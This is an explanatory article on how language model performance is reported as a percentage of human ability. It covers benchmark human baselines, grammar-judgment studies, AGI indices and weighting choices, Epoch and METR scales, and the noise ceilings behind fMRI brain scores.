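El Assadi and colleagues calculate that a score of 85% would be 185% of human performance on the emotion task and 97% on the document-ranking task. The 185% means that a model matches the answer key nearly twice as often as these annotators did, not that it reads emotions nearly twice as well. For example, one message, from someone who feels foolish when customers make dull jokes, could express sadness, anger or surprise, but the key allows only one answer. The 97% is more informative because the annotators largely agreed about which documents were relevant. It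 means that a model ranks documents almost as well as two specialists did on a few dozen queries.

The best model also led people by nine points on ranking documents, so disagreement between annotators isn't the only reason models outscore people. The evidence for the pattern comes only from the English tasks, because only those had two annotators. But Nangia and Bowman had found something similar on GLUE. When they kept only the questions on which all five workers agreed, people's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Part of that increase comes from the selection itself, because five people rarely agree on a wrong answer.

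El Assadi and colleagues also gave 19 of the 26 combinations to nine general-purpose language models, with the same instructions as the annotators. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9 at sorting texts into categories, compared with 79.1 for people. At ranking documents, the best model scored 78.0, compared with 88.3 for people. Overall, the best model scored 94% of the human average. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score closer to people.

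### Languages other than English

The embedding model with the highest overall average scored 124% of the human figure at sorting English texts into categories and 67% at sorting Arabic ones. Judging by its name, its developers probably built it mainly for English, and the texts differed between the languages. But even the best model for each language scored lower than the annotator on sentiment in Arabic, Russian and Norwegian. The Arabic annotator got 38 of 40 texts right, or 95%. With so few texts, that figure could easily be several points off, though chance is unlikely to explain the whole 17.5-point lead. The annotator may also be better or worse at the task than most Arabic speakers.

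Language models have long compared better with people in English than in other languages. When Declerck and colleagues found that people ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, an English benchmark, people still outscored every system on all nine tasks of XTREME, a benchmark that covers dozens of languages.

A test in one form of a language can also overstate how well a system handles the forms people use. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an American emergency service that translates text messages from 55 languages. Two of their colleagues, native speakers of Arabic and Nepali, tried it and both had difficulty. The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use for texting. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. The trial was short and produced no score, and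 the emergency centre's staff had no evaluation data from the supplier. A good score on Modern Standard Arabic would have been little evidence of how well the system would translate the Arabic messages they were likely to get.

### Two ways to test a model's grammar

Even in English, the result can depend on how researchers put the question. Mahowald and colleagues called models' formal competence in English near human-level. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) were much less favourable in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, asking each question ten times. Half of the sentences were correct, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 50%. The models scored 57% and answered yes 75% of the time. On average, 1.8 of a model's ten answers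 to the same question contradicted its usual answer.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it has learned the grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. One of the original sentences, slightly shortened, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", which is missing the verb "won" after "hired". A model passes if it gives the complete version a higher probability.

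On this test, the models got all or nearly all of the pairs right for most kinds of sentence. The exception was nested sentences like the one about the trophy, on which people had also done no better than chance (47.1%). The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 for both versions of GPT-3.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that the pairs had made the test easier for the models, and that nobody had given people the same pairs. They returned to the probabilities of single sentences and looked for the cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones. That cut-off classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as when the models answered the question directly.

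Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why such a cut-off works badly. A sentence's probability depends on its content as well as its grammar. Suppose an everyday sentence has a surprisal of 20 bits and an ungrammatical version of it has 28, while a sentence on an obscure subject has 50 bits and its ungrammatical version has 58. The model gives the grammatical version a higher probability in both pairs, but any cut-off misclassifies at least one of the four sentences. The researchers confirmed on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when each sentence is judged on its own. A cut-off's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

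That answers one objection, but the models still had an easier task than the people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of this research, argues that the results from pairs strongly qualify the original negative findings.

### Competence and performance

The dispute involves a distinction that linguists draw between competence and performance. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. People who are confused by the sentence about the trophy may still know that "the athlete" needs a verb.

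Dentella and colleagues attributed people's occasional mistakes to performance. They took the models' mistakes and inconsistent answers as evidence about competence, because models don't get tired. Hu and colleagues think some of the human answers marked wrong aren't mistakes. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are marked ungrammatical in the answer key. Those speakers may have a slightly different grammar.

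A model's answers can also understate its competence. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that asking a model about a sentence and measuring the sentence's probability are different tests. Ying and colleagues cite a related point from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, that people and machines can get different scores because of how researchers administer a task. For example, Andrew Lampinen showed that models compare better with people on nested sentences when they get the kind of practice that human participants receive.

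Stating a model's score as a percentage of the human score makes sense only if both scores measure the same thing. A teacher who wants a chatbot to check pupils' grammar should compare its answers with a colleague's, including the colleague's mistakes, because the pupils will see only the answers. A scientist who wants to know what grammar a network can learn from text has reason to use the probabilities it assigns to sentences, but should then also allow for people's memory lapses. Dividing a model's score on sentence pairs by people's score on single sentences would serve neither purpose.

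For newer models, the choice of method may matter less. Hu and colleagues also gave four models the same instructions as people, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The two versions of GPT-3 stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Leivada and colleagues questioned the scoring because it had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer. If the result holds, OpenAI's models had outperformed these participants by the time GPT-4 came out in 2023. Later models could score even higher on the 80 sentences, but where people's judgments differ, a higher score would partly show closer agreement with the answer key.

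### Which people should be the reference?

Even with identical questions and conditions, researchers have to choose which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They would get the same instructions, examples and tools as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues would then report the system's percentile in each of ten areas of ability.

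This would be a large improvement on five crowdworkers or three co-authors. The schooling requirement suits tests of reading and reasoning, since the researchers want to know how systems would handle tasks that usually draw on formal education. It suits tests of ordinary conversation less well, because people who left school early can converse too. Language tests would also need a sample of people who speak the language being tested, so "human level" could mean a different score in Arabic than in English. The proposal has not yet been carried out, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

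Experts are a better reference when a system would do an expert's job. Court and colleagues observe that press reports often compare machine translation with having no translation at all. American law requires emergency services to give callers access in their own language, and the normal standard is a qualified interpreter. Almost any system beats no translation, so that comparison can make a system look like progress even when it is worse than an interpreter. But using only linguists as the reference for a test of everyday comprehension would make a model look worse than most of the people it will talk to.

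*Language models and psychological sciences* argues that the right standard of comparison for a language model depends on the purpose. Developers who want an error-free assistant might compare it with ideal performance. Psychologists who want a model of the human mind should compare it with average people and study the mistakes. People make some surprising mistakes, and about a fifth believe, for example, that 400 is more even than 798.

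The strictest comparison is with the best individual human. Declerck and colleagues point out that IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, not a panel of crowdworkers. Language researchers have also begun to use stronger opponents. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

The highest human score depends on how many people take the test, because the best of a thousand people will usually beat the best of ten. For that reason, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top score in their sample. Declerck and colleagues suggest that researchers publish every person's answers, so that others can calculate the average, best and worst scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons,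 asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. With the same details for a language test, a reader could tell whether "90% of human level" refers to a linguist, a panel of five or one worker paid $3.60 an hour.

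## Can many test scores be combined into one percentage?

A human baseline applies to only one test, and a model can be ahead of people on one test and far behind on another. To get a single figure, researchers build an index. They choose which abilities to count, pick tests for each, decide which results earn 0 and which earn 100, and take a weighted average across the abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. On its scale, 100% means artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's.

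### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard table of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the AGI index leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and muscles.

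The ten abilities in the index are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each can contribute up to 10 points to the total.

The index describes tasks but mostly doesn't specify datasets, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this approach to last longer than a fixed set of questions, because such sets usually cover an ability poorly and developers can train models for them. They accept that different graders may reach different totals.

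### The ten points for reading and writing

The reading and writing section is the part of the index closest to language ability. One point is for letters and words, including questions such as how many times "r" appears in "raspberry". Three are for reading, covering sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. Three are for writing, and three are for English usage, which includes finding the typos in a document of several pages.

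A model earns most of these points by reaching a threshold score on a test. A score above 85% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, suggests that it deserves the point for reading sentences. For paragraphs, it has to pass three tests, including LAMBADA, where the pass mark is 80%. A score of 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, is enough for all three writing points.

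One requirement for the usage points is that a model's judgments of whether sentences are grammatical have a correlation above 60% with the official answers. GLUE included the same task, and the best model of 2019 would have met this requirement.

GPT-4 earned 6 of the 10 points. It lost one on letters, one on long documents and two on usage. GPT-5 earned all 10, which could be stated as 100% of a well-educated adult's ability to read and write English. But an essay marked 4 earns as much as one marked 6, and a later model that writes better than GPT-5 would also get 10.

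The figure also depends on what counts as language. Other parts of the index contain points for recognising speech, speaking naturally, telling speech sounds apart, holding words in working memory, and reading and writing quickly. Adding these gives a language component of 22 points. GPT-5 earned 20 of the 22, or 91%. GPT-4 earned 10, or 45%, compared with 60% without the added points.

### Who would score 100%?

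Few adults would score 100% on the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use. For one kind of reasoning, they use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Scores below the human median get no points, scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles get half, and only scores in the top tenth get full points. For knowledge of physics, chemistry and similar subjects, they require the top grade on American advanced school exams, which often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher of those who take them. They describe someone who scores 100% as a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree.

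GPT-5's 57% is therefore not 57% of a typical adult's score. If an adult took every test and scored 80% overall, GPT-5's score would be 71% of that adult's.

A person slightly below the median on the matrices scores zero on them, though they can clearly reason. GPT-4's 0% for reasoning likewise means only that it passed none of the thresholds. Because a score of zero doesn't mean no ability, the two totals don't show that GPT-5 has 2.1 times the ability of GPT-4.

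### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues used equal weights because they wanted the index to reward breadth and didn't know which abilities matter most in an AI system. People's scores on reasoning puzzles predict their scores on other mental tests well, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but the same may not hold for AI. They add that other weights could be reasonable.

An office that wants a model mainly for drafting letters might give 40% of the weight to reading and writing, 20% to general knowledge, and 5% to each of the other areas.

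| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Weight in the AGI index | Weight for the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
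| Vision | 0% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The office's weights raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 77% and GPT-4's from 27% to 46.5%, even though the models and tests are the same. The choice of weights alone could put GPT-5's total anywhere from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5 scores 0% on storing memories and 100% on mathematics and on reading and writing.

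Published weights differ too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds an index on the same theory of abilities but gives half the weight to sensing and moving. It splits the other half equally among language, vision, reasoning and quantitative ability. With those weights, GPT-5's scores in the table combine to 39%, counting sensing and moving as zero because GPT-5 has no body.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the AGI index with taking its list of abilities from a theory that the index's designers can't revise to suit themselves. That makes it harder to change the criteria later. But the paper objects that the designers were still free to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, which weights to use and how to combine the scores.

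### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

An ordinary average lets a high score in one ability offset a low score in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that this exaggerates how general a system is. A system can't make up for having no long-term memory by being very good at calculus.

His alternative uses a family of averages, in which a number p sets how far one ability can compensate for another:

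average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + ... + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For example, a system that scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another gets 62.5% when p is 1, 50% as p approaches 0 and 40% when p is −1. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean. Using the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, he gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

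The low figures are due partly to how the calculation treats zeros. If any score is zero, the average is zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's figure from 24% to about 36%. GPT-5 passed none of the tests of storing memories, but that isn't enough to tell which replacement is closer to the truth.

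Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, and that 24% is closer to those scores than the ordinary average is. This is weak support, because two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing.

His main objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They warn that their total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses in the total depends on the use. It matters little if a model forgets a letter after translating it, but a tutor that forgets every lesson is of limited use even if it explains fractions well.

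### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 framework, which would report ten separate percentiles and no total. They criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI index, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Their scale would be based on people's results, so nobody would have to choose a pass mark.

A profile keeps the information that an average discards. If a system is at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for learning, a school and a bank can each judge what that means for them. Readers can also rank some systems without choosing weights, because a system that is ahead on all ten abilities is ahead in any weighted average. But when one system is better at reasoning and another at learning, a profile doesn't show which is better overall. It is also harder to plot against time, which is one reason people want a single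 number.

Burnell and colleagues would still combine several tests into one score for each ability, and they leave open how to do it. For example, a memory score might cover both facts and events, and someone has to decide how much each counts.

Their profile would have no single entry for language. Reading would fall under perception, writing under generation, vocabulary and other knowledge of a language under memory, and picking up a new language under learning. To get a percentage of human language ability, someone would have to extract these pieces and weight them, which is the difficulty the profile avoids.

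The profile would be a demanding pass mark for human-level ability. Burnell and colleagues discuss the example of a system that scores above the human median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be larger, but most people would probably still fail.

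The two frameworks also treat memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a lack of memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, give people the same tools, and measure only how well each keeps track of information over time. A chatbot that looks up its notes from last week could get little credit for memory under the first framework but a good deal under the second.

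### Do the tests measure separate abilities?

Averaging scores for ten abilities makes most sense if the tests measure ten different things. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns explains two ways to check it. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, so models that do well on one reading test should do well on another. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. If models' scores on a reading test tracked their geography scores as closely as their scores on other reading tests, there would be little evidence that the test measured reading in particular.

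Language models tend to fail the second check. Kearns describes a study of 591 models in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort test scores into abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which the AGI index is based on. They couldn't get an acceptable fit with separate abilities. Instead, they found one general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, plus a smaller one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

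Kearns suspected that such general factors are largely a stand-in for size. Bigger models do better on almost everything, so their scores rise together even if the tests require different abilities. The usual statistical model treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

score = (weight × ability) + error

He added a second step, in which each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's parameter count. He also allowed for lucky guesses and for scores that rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models grow.

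He tested this on 4,395 openly available language models and 19 multiple-choice tests from BIG-Bench Hard, with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and following the logic of a statement. Once he included model size, the dominant general factor disappeared, and the new statistical model fit the data better than the usual one after adjusting for complexity. He also estimated abilities from some of the tests and used those estimates to predict scores on a test he had held back. These predictions were more accurate than those from a rival method that ignores errors specific to each test.

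The results support separating size from ability when analysing scores, but Kearns says his method can't show that size causes the improvement. The models came from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so the pattern could differ in the latest commercial systems. The 19 tests also don't cover the ten abilities in the AGI index, so his findings can't be used to correct the 57% figure.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their list describes what educated adults can do, which needn't match how abilities are grouped inside a model. This is a fair defence of the list but a weaker defence of the tests, because a model may solve a puzzle from memory if it saw the puzzle in training, while a person would have to reason it out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to guard against this.

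### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely quoted measure of AI progress from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses a relative of item response theory, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and an Epoch page from September 2026 gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, 167. These scores aren't presented as percentages of human ability, though people sometimes turn them into percentages.

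GPT-6 Astra's score is 33% higher than GPT-4's, but that doesn't make it 33% more able. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It could equally have chosen 30 and 50. The gaps between models would have stayed the same, but GPT-4 would have scored 25.8 and GPT-6 Astra 67, which is 160% higher.

The index does let us compare the gaps between scores. GPT-5 is 24.2 points above GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, so the second advance was about 70% as large as the first. That ratio is the same wherever the zero is set, provided Epoch's statistical model is right. A human score on the index would show whether humans or a model were ahead and by how many points, but the model's score as a percentage of the human score would still depend on where the zero was set.

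METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses a different kind of scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time has a true zero, so ratios between horizons are meaningful. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%, which could reduce the ratio to about 49.

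The ratio between two models' time horizons can change with the success rate at which they are measured. Suppose one model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, another completes half of those that take two hours, and both complete 80% of those that take 20 minutes. The second model's horizon is twice as long at a 50% success rate and the same at 80%. Someone who can check and redo failed work might care more about the comparison at 50%, and someone who can't might care more about the one at 80%.

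A time horizon has no matching human figure to divide it by. GPT-5's 214 minutes are 9% of a 40-hour working week and 0.2% of a 2,000-hour working year, but neither period is the limit of what a person can do. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, so the measure is weak evidence of how well a model follows a conversation. In May 2026 METR also called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours".

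## What does it mean for a model to explain 100% of the explainable brain activity?

Percentages based on brain activity describe how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity while both process the same text. They don't depend on what the model does when given a task, as benchmark indices and time horizons do. The "up to 100%" that Thompson quotes comes from *The neural architecture of language*, by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021).

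### How an encoding study works

To get such a figure, researchers build an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's internal activity. Schrimpf and colleagues gave the most weight to a dataset from ten people who read short passages during fMRI. Participants saw each sentence three times, for four seconds each time. The researchers used the localizer task to find each person's language network and kept only the voxels inside it. The larger of the dataset's two experiments had 384 sentences, so each voxel yielded 384 numbers, one for its response to each sentence.

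Next, the researchers gave the same sentences to language models. The most successful was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 1.6 billion parameters. It processes text in 48 layers, and each layer turns a token into a list of 1,600 numbers. The researchers collected these numbers, which are the model's internal activity, one layer at a time.

They then fitted a regression for each voxel. It looks for a weight for each of the 1,600 numbers, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the voxel's responses:

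predicted response = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ... + w₁₆₀₀u₁₆₀₀

Here u₁ to u₁₆₀₀ are the model's numbers for a sentence, and w₁ to w₁₆₀₀ are the weights. Each voxel has its own weights, and the language model does not change.

The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the sentences, or about 307. With 1,600 weights and only 307 sentences, a regression can reproduce the responses exactly, noise included, so a good fit to those sentences doesn't show that it can predict responses to new ones. The researchers therefore tested it on the remaining 20%, which had not been used in the fitting. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth of the sentences each time.

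Finally, they compared the predictions with the recordings using Pearson's correlation, written r. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the recordings and 0 if the two have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of the predictions, so predictions that were all ten times too small could still have a correlation of 1.

### The noise ceiling

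No model can predict everything in a recording. The scanner adds noise, nerve cells fire partly at random, and a reader's thoughts may drift to lunch. Someone who reads the same sentence three times produces three different recordings. The noise ceiling is the estimated highest score that any model could reach despite this noise. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives a formula for it:

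noise ceiling = √(variance of the response to the text / total variance of the recording)

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. Suppose a voxel's response to the text has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, for a total of 4. A model that knew the response to the text perfectly would still have a correlation of only √(1/4), or 0.5, with the recording. The brain score divides a model's correlation by this ceiling:

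brain score = correlation between predictions and recordings / noise ceiling

A model with a correlation of 0.4 for this voxel would have a brain score of 80%.

Dividing by the ceiling lets researchers compare results from recordings of different quality. If they averaged four readings of each sentence, the variance of the noise would fall from 3 to 0.75 and the ceiling would rise to 0.76. The model's correlation would rise from 0.4 to about 0.6 without any improvement in the model, but its brain score would still be 80%.

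Recordings of the brain's response to a text always contain noise, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated it by predicting one participant's recordings from those of the other participants, with the same kind of regression they used for language models. They repeated this with groups of different sizes and extrapolated to an infinitely large group. A brain score of 100% therefore means that a language model predicts a person's brain activity as well as recordings from an unlimited number of other people would, according to this estimate.

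### GPT-2 XL's scores on three datasets

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models. The simplest give each word the same list of numbers in every context, and the largest are transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. They reported each model's score for its best layer. Besides the passages, they used recordings from electrodes on the surface of five people's brains as they read single sentences word by word, and fMRI recordings from five people as they listened to stories of about five minutes.

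GPT-2 XL did best across the three datasets. The last two columns below are calculated from its brain scores and the published ceilings.

| Recordings | Noise ceiling | Brain score | Correlation | Share of recorded variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, read during fMRI | 0.32 | About 100% | About 0.32 | About 10% |
| Single sentences, read with electrodes | 0.17 | About 100% | About 0.17 | About 3% |
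| Stories, heard during fMRI | 0.20 | 32% | 0.064 | 0.4% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions account for. For the passages, 0.32 squared is about 0.10, so a model with a score of 100% leaves about 90% of the variance in the recordings unexplained. The squares are approximate because the correlations are medians over many voxels and people. The two figures are compatible because the 100% is relative to only the part of the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues estimated to be predictable, while the 90% is relative to everything the scanner recorded.

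Some of the remaining 90% may not be noise. Suppose a sentence about a tractor reminds one participant of the farm where she grew up. She might respond strongly to it every time, but if the other participants' recordings don't predict her response, this method counts it as unexplainable.

A low ceiling makes a score of 100% less impressive. Schrimpf and colleagues mention that recordings from single cells in a monkey's visual system can have a ceiling of 0.82. A model that reached that ceiling would explain about 67% of the recorded variance, and a flawed model could score much further below it than below a low ceiling. They don't know whether recordings of language processing could ever be that reliable, and they call for experiments that present each sentence many times.

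GPT-2 XL's 32% for the stories is quoted less often than its 100%, though listening to a story is closer to everyday language use than reading isolated sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the models scored lower on the stories because stories may require context from further back, while the models focused on local coherence.

The 32% is also a share of the highest possible correlation. As a share of the explainable variance, it would be 0.32 squared, or about 10%. The two shares are equal at 100%, but below that they can differ a lot. In a later experiment, researchers used GPT-2 XL to predict the average response of the language network in five people who had read 1,000 sentences. The correlation was 0.38 and the highest possible was 0.56, so the model reached 68% of the highest possible correlation but explained 46% of the explainable variance.

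### What the scores say about prediction

Schrimpf and colleagues were more interested in why some models scored higher than others. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44) and to predict reading times better (r = 0.67). The researchers concluded that the human language system is optimised for prediction in order to extract meaning. This fits predictive coding, which *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* describes as the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and uses its errors to revise those predictions.

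The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the models' brain scores, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant for the electrode recordings. The researchers used existing models, which differed in size and design as well as in how well they predicted words. They wanted to retrain many models on different tasks to separate these influences, but that would have cost too much.

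*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another possible explanation. To predict words well, a network has to learn which words are nouns, what a passage is about and much else. A brain that uses the same information to understand a sentence could resemble the network even if it made no predictions.

### When reliability is mistaken for the ceiling

Many researchers estimate the noise ceiling from split-half reliability. They divide repeated brain recordings for the same text into two halves and calculate the correlation between them. The result is the highest share of the variance that a model could explain. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) warn in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* that people often mistake it for the highest correlation a model could reach, because split-half reliability is itself a correlation.

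In the earlier example, the voxel's response to the text has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3. If someone reads every sentence twice, both recordings contain the same response but different noise, so the correlation between them is 1/4, or 0.25. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so their correlation with either recording is higher, at √0.25, or 0.5.

Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.25 with one of the recordings. That is half of the highest possible correlation. The model explains 0.25 squared, or 6.25%, of the variance, which is a quarter of the 25% that a perfect model would explain. But researchers who took the reliability as the ceiling would report a score of 100%.

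If the model predicted the average of the two recordings, which contains less noise, the ceiling would rise to 0.63 and the model's correlation to about 0.32, which is still half the ceiling. Researchers usually account for the lower noise with the Spearman-Brown correction, but they still have to take the square root of the result.

Readers can correct this mistake by multiplying the published percentage by the square root of the reliability that the researchers used as the ceiling. A reported 100% becomes 90% with a reliability of 0.81, and 30% with a reliability of 0.09. The mistake therefore matters most for noisy recordings, which are common in research on language. A systematic literature review by Van Bree and colleagues suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one.

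### When the ceiling comes from other people

Schrimpf and colleagues didn't use split-half reliability, so this mistake doesn't explain their 100%. But their way of estimating the ceiling has a different problem. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) document it in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, a paper Martin Schrimpf co-supervised. They analysed five common methods and tested them on simulated recordings whose true ceiling they knew. When the recordings came from different people, the methods tended to set the ceiling too low, which makes brain scores too high.

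People's brains respond differently to the same text, so a ceiling estimated from other people's recordings can be too low. One woman's voxel might respond mainly to how vivid a sentence is, while the voxel in the same place in other people's brains also responds to how sad it is. Suppose the true ceiling for her voxel is 0.4 and, with all noise removed, her response has a correlation of 0.8 with everyone else's average response. Researchers who compare her recording with the others' average will get a ceiling of at most 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, however many people they test. A language model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.32 with her recording would score 100%, though its true score is 80%. The model can exceed this estimate because the regression has separate weights for her voxel.

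The method used by Schrimpf and colleagues is better in one respect, because its regression can combine other people's voxels in whatever proportions best fit the target person's. With enough people and a long enough recording, it could therefore find the true ceiling. But each additional person adds voxels that the regression has to weight using the same limited amount of text, which makes its predictions worse. The formula for extrapolating to an infinite group also assumes that the predictions stop improving fairly soon as the group grows. In simulations by Maier and colleagues, the method's estimates stayed far below the true ceiling. They think this may explain why researchers who use it often report models that score above 100%.

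The estimated ceiling can also be too high. This can happen with two of the five methods when the response to the text is weak and the recording is short. It can happen with all five if the noise is correlated between recordings, for example because the scanner's signal drifts slowly during a session.

Maier and colleagues don't know how large the error is for language. Two of their three real datasets came from people looking at pictures. The third came from 16 people watching an episode of the TV series *Sherlock*, for which they analysed only visual areas. But their argument applies wherever brain responses differ between people, and they describe these differences as substantial in language areas. Lipkin and colleagues' atlas showed that the language network's location also varies from person to person. So ceilings for language that rely on comparisons between people are probably too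 low, though nobody yet knows by how much.

When researchers know only that the true ceiling is at least as high as their estimate, Maier and colleagues advise them to report an interval instead of a single score. The lower end is the correlation itself, which would be the right score if the recordings contained no noise. The upper end is the usual brain score, capped at 100%.

For GPT-2 XL, the interval would run from 32% to 100% for the passages, 17% to 100% for the single sentences and 6% to 32% for the stories. The true scores are certainly above the lower ends because every brain recording contains noise. But the results for the passages and sentences are compatible both with a model that matches the predictable activity perfectly and with one that falls well short. For the stories, a higher ceiling could only lower the score.

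### Do larger models score higher?

If brain scores measured how close a model was to human language processing, we might expect them to rise as models improve. They seemed to at first, when Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

Another team recorded from electrodes in ten epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast, and compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the average correlation by roughly the same amount, until the improvement levelled off at around seven billion parameters. A model with 66 billion did worse. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported in *Nature Computational Science* that larger models also more closely matched the brain activity of people reading text.

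But larger models also produce longer lists of numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2 produces 768 per token at each layer, and Meta's OPT-66B produces 9,216. A regression that uses OPT-66B therefore has twelve times as many numbers to predict from, and it might do better for that reason alone.

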